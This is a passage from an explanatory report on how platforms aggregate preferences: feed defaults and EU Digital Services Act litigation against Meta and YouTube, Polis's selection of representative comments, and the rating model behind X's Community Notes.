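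Cruz and colleagues also found that simple combinations of the three kinds of preference data they compared performed best. That supports Meta's decision to combine text with behaviour, if the aim is to predict what a user will like. It doesn't show whether the text or the behaviour should take priority when a user has asked for one thing and keeps watching another.

Bonsai, a system from Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL, builds the whole feed from what the user asks for. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe four steps:

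1. The user says in broad terms what they want from the feed.
2. They select the sources that will supply its posts.
3. They write prompts for what should and should not appear.
4. They choose the priorities of the ranking algorithm.

A user might ask for climate research, choose the accounts of 40 scientists, exclude party politics and put new posts ahead of popular ones. They can revise any of this later. DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that MySky, another Bluesky feed, also lets users see how it works and change it.

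Facebook sets the weight of a like or a share for everyone, whereas the fourth step in Bonsai lets users make that kind of decision themselves. People who build their own feeds don't have to agree on an objective with anyone else, so much of the social choice problem disappears for them, but it remains for everyone who doesn't go through the four steps.

It is hard to establish how many people use controls of any kind. Meta (2022) said that an earlier pair of buttons, Show More and Show Less, gave its engineers fewer data points to train on than likes and other interactions, which generate billions of examples. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research to help it understand "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations". Even if one user in ten changed a setting, a high rate compared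 with the surveys at Google and TikTok, the default would still apply to the other nine.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms. Trattner summarizes its two main articles on recommender systems. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, covers a third article, on interface design.

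- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and the ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one at any time. This choice must be "directly and easily accessible" from the section where the ordered content appears.
- Article 38 covers the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission designates. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option without profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour.
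- Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Disclosures about ranking can be very detailed. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the signals behind each prediction. To estimate how long someone will spend in Reels after opening one, Instagram uses how often they watched videos with sound in the past seven days and how much time they spent on an author in the past 84 days. But users can't learn from a list of inputs what the predictions are for. To work out whether the feed prioritizes long sessions over satisfaction, they would also need to know how much weight each prediction gets.

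None of the three articles expressly specifies which feed a user should start with. A platform can apparently keep a profiled default as long as the alternative is easy to reach. EDRi concedes that the Act doesn't expressly require platforms to let users set the alternative as their default, but argues that this requirement follows from Articles 25 and 27.

Article 38 also leaves open how to rank without profiling. EDRi suggests that YouTube could show the videos that other users have watched most in the past hour, day or week. This would count every view as a vote, which again favours the people who watch most. A chronological feed of followed accounts gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. With either method, other people's activity still shapes the feeds of users who opt out of profiling.

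### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In 2025, Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app. That April, the Dutch organization Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam and asked for an urgent ruling before the Dutch parliamentary elections on October 29.

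The district court ruled on October 2, 2025 that Meta had violated Articles 27 and 38. It reasoned that a user who selects the other feed has made an active choice, and that moving to another part of the app isn't a decision to undo it. The judges wrote that making people choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy". They ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly accessible from Facebook's home page, the Reels sections and the home page of Instagram's Android app. If Meta didn't comply within two weeks, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

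Meta said it would appeal and had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*. Meta told the court that any order should end with the election and that the required changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri observes that accepting both arguments would have meant no compliance.

Meta also argued that the Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should handle the issue. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the Act. The argument still has some practical force, because the Commission has not issued an official interpretation of these requirements, and Dutch users now have an option that Meta doesn't have to offer in the same form elsewhere in the EU.

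On October 28, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year. The election had made the case urgent, but it took place before Meta had made the required changes. Meta introduced them on January 6, 2026, but said that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because it was still fixing technical problems.

By then Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law in that appeal, though it still disagreed and said it would argue the point in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) of March 10 upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of noncompliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. It had also argued that a small downward arrow beside "For You" doesn't make clear that another feed exists, but the judges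 thought users would recognize the arrow as a menu.

In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can check how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote at the end of July. If Meta wins, it could bring back the design it uses in the rest of the EU.

Under the October ruling, Dutch users who pick the chronological feed now keep it, but the profiled feed is still the default. Agence Europe described the ruling more broadly, as requiring a default feed without a personal algorithm.

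### The complaint about YouTube

In March 2026 EDRi filed its complaint about YouTube with Belgium's telecommunications regulator. EDRi found that users could get recommendations without profiling only by turning off YouTube History, the list of videos they had watched. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, compared with two clicks to turn profiling back on. YouTube did not mention on any of the screens that recommendations without profiling existed.

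Once a user had turned the history off, the home page showed only a prompt to turn it on again. Recommendations still appeared beside the video that was playing, and EDRi presumes that these didn't use profiling. EDRi argues that Google has a commercial reason for the design, because a profiled feed keeps people watching longer and so shows them more advertisements.

Article 38 requires an option without profiling for each recommender system, and EDRi argues that YouTube's home page lacks one. Google could argue that the blank page meets this requirement because it involves no profiling. EDRi wants YouTube to put a switch on the home page, separate the choice from the watch history and keep the choice until the user changes it. It also asked the Belgian regulator to involve the Commission. There seems to be no public decision on the complaint yet, nor a public reply from Google.

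### Who should set the default

Suppose a platform must choose either a profiled or a chronological feed as the default for its 1,000 users, and 600 of them prefer the profiled one. A majority vote would make that the default, but the default matters mainly to people who won't change it. Suppose also that half of those who prefer the profiled feed would switch to it if it weren't the default, but only a tenth of those who prefer the chronological feed would switch to theirs.

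| Default | Users who prefer the other feed | Of these, switch | Left with the wrong feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Chronological | 600 | 300 | 300 |

The chronological default leaves fewer people with a feed they don't want, even though most users prefer the profiled one. This difference in switching rates is plausible when switching takes five steps in one direction and two in the other. A company can therefore change which default looks better by making one feed harder to leave.

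A majority default is easy to explain, and anyone can check it with a poll. It would also change the default on most large platforms, since chronological feeds led in the YouGov survey. But it ignores who can switch and how much each person loses by not switching.

Choosing the default by likely regret is meant to account for those losses. Regret here means how much better off a person would have been with the other option. If each person who wanted the profiled feed loses 2 units under a chronological one, and each person with the opposite mismatch loses 1 unit, total regret is 600 under the chronological default and 360 under the profiled one. If the two losses are swapped, the totals are 300 and 720. The better default therefore depends on the sizes of these losses, which silent users have never reported.

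People may underestimate the downsides of a default feed based on profiling. Someone who finds a chronological feed dull will notice and may look for a setting, while someone who scrolls for longer than they intended may not connect their scrolling with a setting. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalized recommendations can shift the brain into "autopilot mode".

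A platform could measure regret by randomly assigning new users different defaults, showing everyone the alternative after a month, and asking which they would keep. This would work better than guessing, but people may have grown used to the feed they started with, and many would not reply.

The remaining option is to make everyone choose before the first feed loads. If 300 of the 1,000 users tapped a button at random and the rest knew what they wanted, about 150 would end up with the wrong feed, half as many as under the better of the two defaults.

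That condition may not hold. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) ran an experiment in which people had to pay to choose between two algorithms. They were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they stood to gain. This counts against relying on people to find a hidden setting, since too few will make the effort. It also suggests that people facing a choice screen may not realize how much their choice matters.

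Asking again after users have tried both feeds would help, but it could raise problems under the Act. Article 25 lets the Commission issue guidance against repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made, and the Dutch judges objected to making users choose repeatedly. The company also designs the screen that asks the question, so it could make one button larger or describe one feed more warmly. Asking once in neutral terms, saving the answer, and keeping the setting easy to find still seems better than either default.

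A choice screen can only offer a few preset feeds, however. A user who taps "For You" hasn't said whether a share should count for more than a like, and few people would answer dozens of such questions before seeing a post, so someone still has to set those weights for everyone who picks that feed.

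## Polis: choosing representative comments from incomplete votes

Polis is an open-source tool for online consultations. An organiser starts a conversation with a few short comments on a topic. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each one and, unlike with a choice screen, can add their own comments for others to vote on. Taiwan's government used Polis to consult the public on how to regulate Uber.

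The organiser then needs a short list of comments that represents what people think, although almost nobody has voted on all of them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the Uber conversation submitted 197 comments and that each participant voted on an average of 10.57 of them, or about 5%. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 comments and about 32 votes per participant.

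### A fair share of a short list

Halpern and colleagues treat choosing comments as approval-based committee voting. The *m* comments are candidates for *k* committee seats, and each of the *n* voters approves as many comments as they like.

The simplest rule selects the *k* comments that the most people agree with. Suppose 51 of 100 people agree only with one set of ten comments, and the other 49 agree only with a different set of ten. With *k* = 10, the rule would select nothing that the 49 agree with.

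A condition called justified representation prevents this. In any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some comment, at least one member must approve a comment on the chosen list. With 100 people and ten seats, the threshold is ten, so the list must include a comment that at least one of the 49 approves.

With two seats, the threshold is 50:

| Comment | People who approve it | Approvals |
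|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 60 | 60 |
| Q | 1 to 55 | 55 |
| R | 51 to 100 | 50 |

R has just enough supporters to qualify for representation. Choosing P and R gives all 100 people a comment they approve. Choosing P and Q also satisfies justified representation, because the condition requires only one of R's supporters to approve a chosen comment, and ten of them approve P. But the other 40 approve neither P nor Q.

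Extended justified representation is stricter. If a group is at least ℓ times the threshold size and agrees on at least ℓ comments, one of its members must approve at least ℓ comments on the list. In the example with ten seats, someone among the 51 must approve at least five chosen comments, and someone among the 49 must approve at least four.

Proportional approval voting always meets this stronger condition. Each person gives a list one point for the first comment on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, and the list with the highest total wins. A list with five comments from each camp would score 228 points, compared with 149 for a list of ten comments from the larger camp.

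Polis tries to protect minorities by sorting participants into two to five groups with similar votes and reporting the comments that distinguish each group. This does not formally guarantee that protection. Gelauff also could not reproduce the groups from the published votes, because each calculation starts from the result of the previous one. Recalculating from the final votes gave the same number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice method than by the one from Polis.

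### Why a fixed plan needs so many votes

In Halpern and colleagues' model, each arriving participant sees up to *t* comments. Before voting starts, a non-adaptive method fixes which comments each person will see. This prevents early voters from influencing what later voters see, but it can require an impractical number of votes.

Suppose the organiser will choose two comments and each participant votes on two. Half the participants approve only comment X, and the other half approve both Y and Z. X has to be chosen, since its supporters approve nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the organiser can't identify X from their separate totals. To do that, the organiser has to ask the same people about two of the three.

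A fixed plan includes such a pair only by luck. A plan that covers one pair in 18 has at most a one-in-six chance of including a useful pair. Without a useful pair, choosing two of the three comments at random includes X two times in three. The plan therefore succeeds at most five times in six, even if each question reveals how the whole population would vote on the pair. To do reliably better, it has to cover a large share of the possible pairs, whose number grows as *m*² and was 19,306 in the Uber conversation.

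Longer lists allow harder cases. When a list has six seats, seven comments can all have the same approval and every pair can have the same overlap, so the plan has to cover sets of three. A computer search found a case that requires sets of eleven.

| Method | What each question reveals | Questions needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, two or more seats | Everyone's votes on *t* comments | At least *m*² |
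| Fixed plan, six or more seats | Everyone's votes on *t* comments | At least *m*³ |
| Fixed plan, very long lists | Everyone's votes on *t* comments | At least *m*¹¹ |
| Adaptive | Everyone's votes on *t* comments | At most *mk*² log *k* |
| Adaptive | One person's votes on *t* comments | At most *mk*⁶ log *k* log *m* |

The *m*¹¹ result is barely relevant to an ordinary summary because it applies only to lists of at least 72 comments. At 72 comments, the proof only rules out success rates above about 98.6%. Proving that a fixed plan fails half the time requires a list of more than 3,600 comments.

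Even *m*³ is a serious obstacle. The Uber comments form about 1.25 million sets of three, and a person who votes on 20 comments sees 1,140 of these sets. At that rate, showing every set to 100 people would take at least 110,000 participants. The conversation had 1,921 participants, according to Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*.

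### Using earlier votes to choose the next question

An adaptive method uses the votes so far to decide what to ask next. The one that Halpern and colleagues propose searches for a list with a high score under proportional approval voting:

1. Start with any *k* comments as a provisional list.
2. Show each new participant the whole list and *t* − *k* other comments, until enough people have voted on every comment.
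3. Estimate how much each outside comment would add to the average score per person.
4. Add the comment with the largest gain and remove the one that now contributes least.
5. Repeat until no outside comment would add as much as 1/*k*.

The stopping rule ensures justified representation. Suppose a group containing 1/*k* of the participants all approved the same comment but approved nothing on the list. Adding that comment would gain one point from each of them, an average of at least 1/*k* across all participants, so the search would not have stopped. A similar argument covers the extended condition.

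The method also solves the problem with X, Y and Z if each person can vote on three comments. If the provisional list is Y and Z, new participants see all three. Half of them approve X but neither Y nor Z, so X has a large gain and the method adds it to the list.

Since each estimate comes from a limited number of people, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. The number of participants required is at most

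578 × *H* × ⌈(*m* − *k*)/(*t* − *k*)⌉ × [α*k*²/((1 − α)*k* + 1)]³ × log(4*mk*⁴/δ)

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Setting α to 1 gives the full guarantee. A smaller α protects only groups 1/α times as large as usual, but for any fixed α below 1 the requirement grows as *k*³ instead of *k*⁶, apart from logarithms.

For choosing five comments from the Uber conversation, with 20 votes per person and a 5% chance of failure, the formula still gives about 4.3 billion participants. Protecting only groups of twice the usual size lowers this to about 13 million. The theorem shows that the number of participants needed grows slowly with the number of comments, but an organiser with 2,000 participants can't use it to determine whether the list will be representative.

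The evidence for smaller conversations comes from experiments in which Halpern and colleagues replayed 13 Polis conversations with 87 to 1,000 participants. They tested a version of the algorithm that uses votes more efficiently by reusing old ones, showing promising comments more often and making swaps sooner. It chose five, seven or ten comments from 20 votes per person. In 83% of the tests, the final list met a standard that guarantees extended justified representation. In the rest, it protected groups a third larger than the usual threshold. Picking the most approved comments missed the standard in 38% of tests, even with everyone's votes on every comment.

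They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. When they chose the ten most approved of 2,135 comments, about a quarter of the 608 voters approved at most one of those ten. Proportional approval voting with full information reduced that share to less than a tenth. The adaptive method came close to that result with only 20 votes per person.

The Polis replays needed votes that nobody had cast, so Halpern and colleagues filled the gaps with collaborative filtering. The predicted votes may follow simpler patterns than real ones, which could make the task easier. But the researchers also made it harder by removing comments that more than 60% of people approved.

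Lindeboom and colleagues have a simpler aim, to maximize the number of people who approve at least one chosen comment. They found a similar gap between methods, with fixed ones needing at least about *m*² votes and adaptive ones roughly *m*. When choosing eight of 1,000 comments, 432,920 votes are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, about 54% of the best possible coverage.

Their method did much better than that on 18 Polis data sets, whose missing votes they also had to fill in artificially. With about 20 votes per person, it achieved 85% to 95% of the coverage it would have had with full information. When one answer in ten was wrong, this fell to between 70% and 80%.

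### What the existing votes can prove

After a conversation ends, an organiser can't ask more questions but can still check a proposed list. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) sorts each person's votes into approved, disapproved and unknown. A list is possibly representative if it satisfies justified representation under some way of filling in the unknown votes, and necessarily representative if it does so under every way.

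There are far too many ways to fill in the missing votes to try them all, but checking one is enough for each question. For necessary representation, the organiser assumes the worst case, in which people reject every chosen comment they haven't voted on and approve all the other comments they haven't voted on. For possible representation, the organiser assumes that anyone with a missing vote on a chosen comment approves every comment they haven't voted on, and that everyone else rejects every comment they haven't voted on.

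Suppose an organiser has chosen two comments for 100 people, and 40 have approved at least one. Among the other 60, 15 have approved a rival comment, 12 have rejected it and 33 haven't voted on it. If all 33 would approve the rival, then at most 48 people support it and neither chosen comment, which is below the threshold of 50. If only eight people had rejected the rival, that maximum would be 52, and the organiser couldn't be sure that the group was below the threshold.

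We learn little from these checks when votes are very sparse. If the Uber participants had each voted on a random 5% of comments, about 58% of them would have seen none of the comments on a given list of ten. Most of those people wouldn't have seen a given rival comment either, so almost any list of ten would be possibly representative, but none would be necessarily representative.

An organiser could get a firm answer by asking everybody to vote on the ten chosen comments. If more than 90% of people approve at least one, the rest are too few to form a group of the required size, whatever they think of the other 187 comments. This would take ten votes per person, about as many as people actually cast. But the organiser would first have to find a list that meets this threshold, and there may not be one.

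Imber and colleagues proved that both checks are fast for justified representation, but left the extended version open.

### Who takes part and what they see

All these guarantees apply to the people who vote. Halpern and colleagues assume that each new participant is a random draw from the population, but in practice organisers send out links, and people decide whether and when to respond.

Kehne (2026) points out in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* that if each person has some fixed chance of participating, a method can represent the population only as weighted by those chances. Suppose the participants are the 40 heavy and 16 light users who answered the survey in the earlier example. With three seats, a group needs a third of the participants to claim one. The light users make up 80% of the platform but only 29% of participants, so they would have no claim to a seat even if they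 all agreed.

A true random sample would solve this, but Kehne shows that it may have to be large. With ten seats, a group making up a tenth of the population must get one, but a group making up an eleventh need not, so the sample must be large enough to distinguish shares less than a percentage point apart. Kehne's method needs a sample that grows roughly as *k*⁴ log *m*, even if everyone in it votes on every comment. In the worst case, any method needs at least about *k*³ people. If every group larger than *n*/(*k* + 1) had to be represented, no sample size would be enough.

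People who start voting may not finish. Gelauff found that a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, which is too few for a method that needs 20 from each. Polis generally excludes people with fewer than seven votes from its groups. If people quit because none of the comments interested them, their missing votes are not random.

The choice of comments to show also affects the result. Gelauff worked out the priority that Polis gives each comment from its source code:

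priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *p* and *a* are the shares of passes and agreements, adjusted so that new comments start at one half. *E* measures how strongly the comment separates the groups, and *S* is its number of votes. The last factor favours new comments. If *E* is the same, a comment that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected after ten votes each. A few early passes can also keep a comment from being shown for a long time.

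An adaptive method that looks for approved comments has a similar weakness. If one side's supporters arrive first, their votes determine what the others see. Gelauff notes that a bug made Polis choose comments with equal probability between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers might be able to measure such effects by comparing conversations from that period with others.

Organisers have a large influence too. They prepared a median of 23 opening comments, and in conversations with many open comments they rejected 45% of participants' submissions. The median participant voted on 93% of the available comments in conversations with short lists, compared with 15% in the others. Votes on a short list are nearly complete only because the organiser has excluded most ideas or added them too late. Even the adaptive method gives no guarantee for comments that arrive after most people have voted.

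### From comments to a platform's objective

Justified representation is almost useless for choosing a single objective. With one place to fill, the threshold is the entire population, so the condition applies only when everyone approves the same option. It becomes useful when a platform has several places to fill, such as the top ten comments under a post or the preset feeds on a choice screen.

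*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) keeps the platform's existing objective and adds justified representation as a constraint. Its procedure repeatedly picks the comment that the largest number of unrepresented people approve, until no group of *n*/*k* people lacks representation. It then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

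They tested it on ten questions about campus protests, choosing eight comments for each. The questions came from Remesh, a commercial system similar to Polis. The ratio in the table is the total score without the constraint divided by the total score with it.

| Objective | People with no approved comment | With the constraint | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Approval across political groups | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
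| Text classifier for constructive comments | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The constraint lowered the objective's score only slightly because one or two comments were enough to satisfy it, so at least six of the eight places could be filled to maximize the score. If users fall into γ groups that each share an approved comment, the best score without the constraint is at most *k*/(*k* − γ) times the best score with it, or 1.33 times for eight places and two groups. Without such groups, this ratio can reach *k* for objectives based on approvals, and it has no upper limit when the objective is a text classifier's score.

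A couple of popular comments can satisfy justified representation, so the rest of the list may represent hardly anyone new. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) therefore also tested a balanced version that assigns about the same number of people to each comment. On controversial questions, when the list was very short, the rules based on representation left the fewest people without a comment they approved of. Picking the most approved comments did no better than picking at random. With somewhat longer lists, choosing for variety could beat both justified representation and the balanced version, and no rule was best on every measure.

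Both studies relied on votes that Remesh had mostly predicted, although Hafid and colleagues got similar results from a British data set with complete votes. Neither study tested a live ranking.

A platform would also have to decide whose approvals to count. Revel and colleagues ask whether this should be all users or only those who saw the post, and warn that likes may not reflect approval. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and 80 of them like at least one comment under it. If the platform counts all 1,000 viewers and has eight places to fill, a group needs 125 members to qualify. Only 80 people liked anything, so no group is large enough, and any eight comments satisfy the condition, including eight that nobody liked. If the platform counts only the 80, the condition protects groups as small as ten but ignores the other 920 viewers.

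## Community Notes: agreement between opposed raters

On Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to everybody only if raters from opposed camps approve of it, whereas a short list from Polis can include one comment for each camp. The algorithm's method is a form of bridging, which means favouring items that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

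Twitter (now X) launched the program as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first a note needed at least five ratings, 84% of them helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe two problems with this rule in *Birdwatch*. A large group may approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe, and researchers had found that organised groups could abuse the rule. The company replaced the rule with a model that estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for its raters' viewpoints.

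Since July 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI, though volunteers still do the rating. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

### Separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm records this as 1, 0.5 or 0. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as follows:

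predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater intercept. It is high for lenient raters and low for strict ones.
- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, the part of a note's appeal that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

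Nobody tells the algorithm what a rater's politics are. It starts with small random factors and adjusts all the numbers to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × sum of squared intercepts + 0.03 × sum of squared factors

The first sum covers only the ratings that people have given. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar factors, and those who keep disagreeing end up on opposite sides. The model can still compare two raters with no notes in common through other people who share notes with each of them. This matters because the table is very sparse. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, or about one rating for every 12,000 possible pairs of rater and note.

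Collaborative filters have long used the same equation. A film site would use the product of the factors to find films that suit a particular user. Community Notes estimates the product to remove it, then scores the note by its intercept, which is the same for every reader. X shows the note if the intercept is above about 0.40.

To appear, a note must also have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes very one-sided notes. According to X's *Contributor scores*, a contributor's ratings don't count until they have made at least ten, and X filters out contributors whose helpfulness scores are too low. X also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups. But the intercept largely determines whether a note is published. The intercepts that Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated almost perfectly separated the notes X had published from those it had rated unhelpful.

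### A popular note that loses

Suppose two notes each have 50 ratings. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.3, let every rater be equally lenient, and give raters on the left a factor of −1 and raters on the right a factor of +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 45 of 45 | 20 of 25 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 5 | 20 of 25 |
| Total | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
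| Note factor | −0.50 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Note A has more approvals, and the old 84% rule would have published it and rejected Note B. The new model reverses both decisions. For Note A, it predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from a right-wing rater, which matches the actual ratings. The model therefore attributes most of Note A's popularity to the note's factor, and the note's intercept stays below 0.40.

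In this example the intercept is almost exactly the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ. Note A scores 100% on one side and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. The five raters on the right together have as much influence as the 45 on the left, so each rater on the right counts nine times as much as one on the left. Survey weighting tries to match each group's share of the users, whereas bridging gives the two sides roughly equal weight, even if one is much larger on the platform.

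### Why intercepts carry a heavier penalty

The penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated a note at all. Suppose ten people on the left have called a note helpful and nobody on the right has seen it. These ratings are 0.7 above the mean, but we can't tell from them whether the note is good or appeals to the left.

The algorithm then chooses the explanation with the smallest penalty. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint factors, it attributes five sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint and one sixth to the note.

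| Penalty on intercepts | Penalty on factors | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

If the two penalties were swapped, the note would pass the 0.40 threshold without any ratings from the right. With the penalties X uses, the predicted rating for someone on the right is −0.17, lower than any rating they could give. In effect, the algorithm treats opponents who haven't rated the note as if they would reject it.

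If one person on the right also rates the note helpful, the intercept in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.67. In practice, factors are spread along the axis and X requires a minimum number of helpful ratings, so a published note would usually have broader support than this. Still, when few people from one side rate a note, the result depends heavily on whether they are typical of their side.

### Inviting a random sample

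The contributors who rate a note may well not be typical. In the pilot, most ratings came from contributors who found a note while using Twitter normally, so people who followed the author of a post were more likely to rate the notes on it. X tries to attract a wider range of raters with notifications and a tab of ten posts that need more ratings (described in X's *Needs Your Help ranking*), but contributors still decide which of these notes to rate.

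X therefore has an additional check, the population-sample filter. It invites randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and keeps track of which ratings come from these invitations. Once a note has eight such ratings, X runs a separate fit to get a second intercept from the sample. It withholds the note if three conditions all hold:

- The sample intercept is at least 0.15 lower than the ordinary one.
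- The sample intercept is below 0.3.
- The sample includes at least two raters from each side.

These invented cases, each with eight sampled ratings, show how the conditions work together:

| Ordinary intercept | Sample intercept | Sampled raters on each side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 5 and 3 | Withheld |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5 and 3 | Shown, because the sample intercept is above 0.3 |
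| 0.42 | 0.29 | 5 and 3 | Shown, because the gap is only 0.13 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 7 and 1 | Shown, because one side has too few raters |

The gap condition tests whether the people who chose to rate the note liked it more than a random sample did. The ceiling protects notes that people in the sample also liked, even if they liked them a little less than those who chose to rate. The third condition is needed because a sample from one side provides little evidence about agreement between the two sides.

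A test based on eight ratings is noisy. Suppose 75% of contributors on each side would call a note helpful, which gives an intercept of 0.45 in the simplified model. If four people from each side respond, the filter blocks the note when four or fewer of the eight approve, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Now suppose only half of contributors on each side would approve, but the note reached 0.45 because its early raters were unusually favorable. The filter would block it about 64% of the time. Waiting for more sampled ratings would reduce both kinds of error but delay the decision.

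Random invitations correct for who happens to come across a note but not for who accepts the invitation, which is the problem Google and TikTok face with their surveys. The sample also comes from people who signed up to check facts, who may differ from the much larger number who only read posts. The filter can only hold notes back, so it can't help a good note whose early raters happened to be hostile.

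### Who does the rating

A small minority of contributors supply most of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings and the top 10% gave 61.5%. That works out to an average of about 4,600 ratings per person in the top 1%, compared with about 85 per person outside the top 10%. These figures exclude anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so participation among everyone who signed up is even more unequal.

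*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which covers the public data from 2021 to 2025, found that the busiest raters were selective about what they rated and substantially more polarized than contributors overall.

Bridging offers some protection, because a thousand ratings from one end of the axis can't get a note published by themselves. But heavy raters also help determine what the axis measures. The algorithm fits the axis to the ratings it has, and it can place a person with thousands of ratings much more precisely than a person with twenty, whose factor the penalty pulls towards zero. If the busiest raters disagree mainly about national politics, the axis will mostly reflect that disagreement.

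Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes written by people. AI can write as many notes as the program will accept, but each new note competes for the same volunteers' attention.

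Small language communities have fewer raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among the 2.33 million. These had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, against 10.85% overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Greek and Hindi were below the overall rate before the adjustment, and only Hindi was after it, at 9.29%. They conclude that X should recruit more raters in the languages the program reaches least. Lowering the threshold would be riskier, because a coordinated group would be easier to assemble in a small community.

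### How often good notes go unpublished

Nobody has a list of which notes are truly helpful, so researchers have to use simulations to measure how often the algorithm is wrong. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) simulates notes of known quality and raters with known biases. It measures the suppression rate, which is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate, which is the share of unhelpful notes that it publishes.

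When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones, but it suppressed a substantial fraction in simulations with more realistic behaviour. So the algorithm works well when everyone rates every note, and less well when people choose what to rate. Polarized notes also made the results less reliable. When raters preferred notes from the opposite side, both error rates fell, because each note got more ratings from people inclined to disagree with it.

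It is unclear which pattern real contributors follow. Studies of Birdwatch that Wojcik and colleagues cite found that people tended to rate content written from an opposing political perspective. This may not be the favourable case, because a post and the note under it have different authors. A rater who looks for opponents' posts will often find notes correcting those posts, and people on the rater's own side probably wrote many of those notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on the same side of the axis as their authors.

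The real data do show that X publishes fewer notes on divisive subjects:

| Topic | Notes | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
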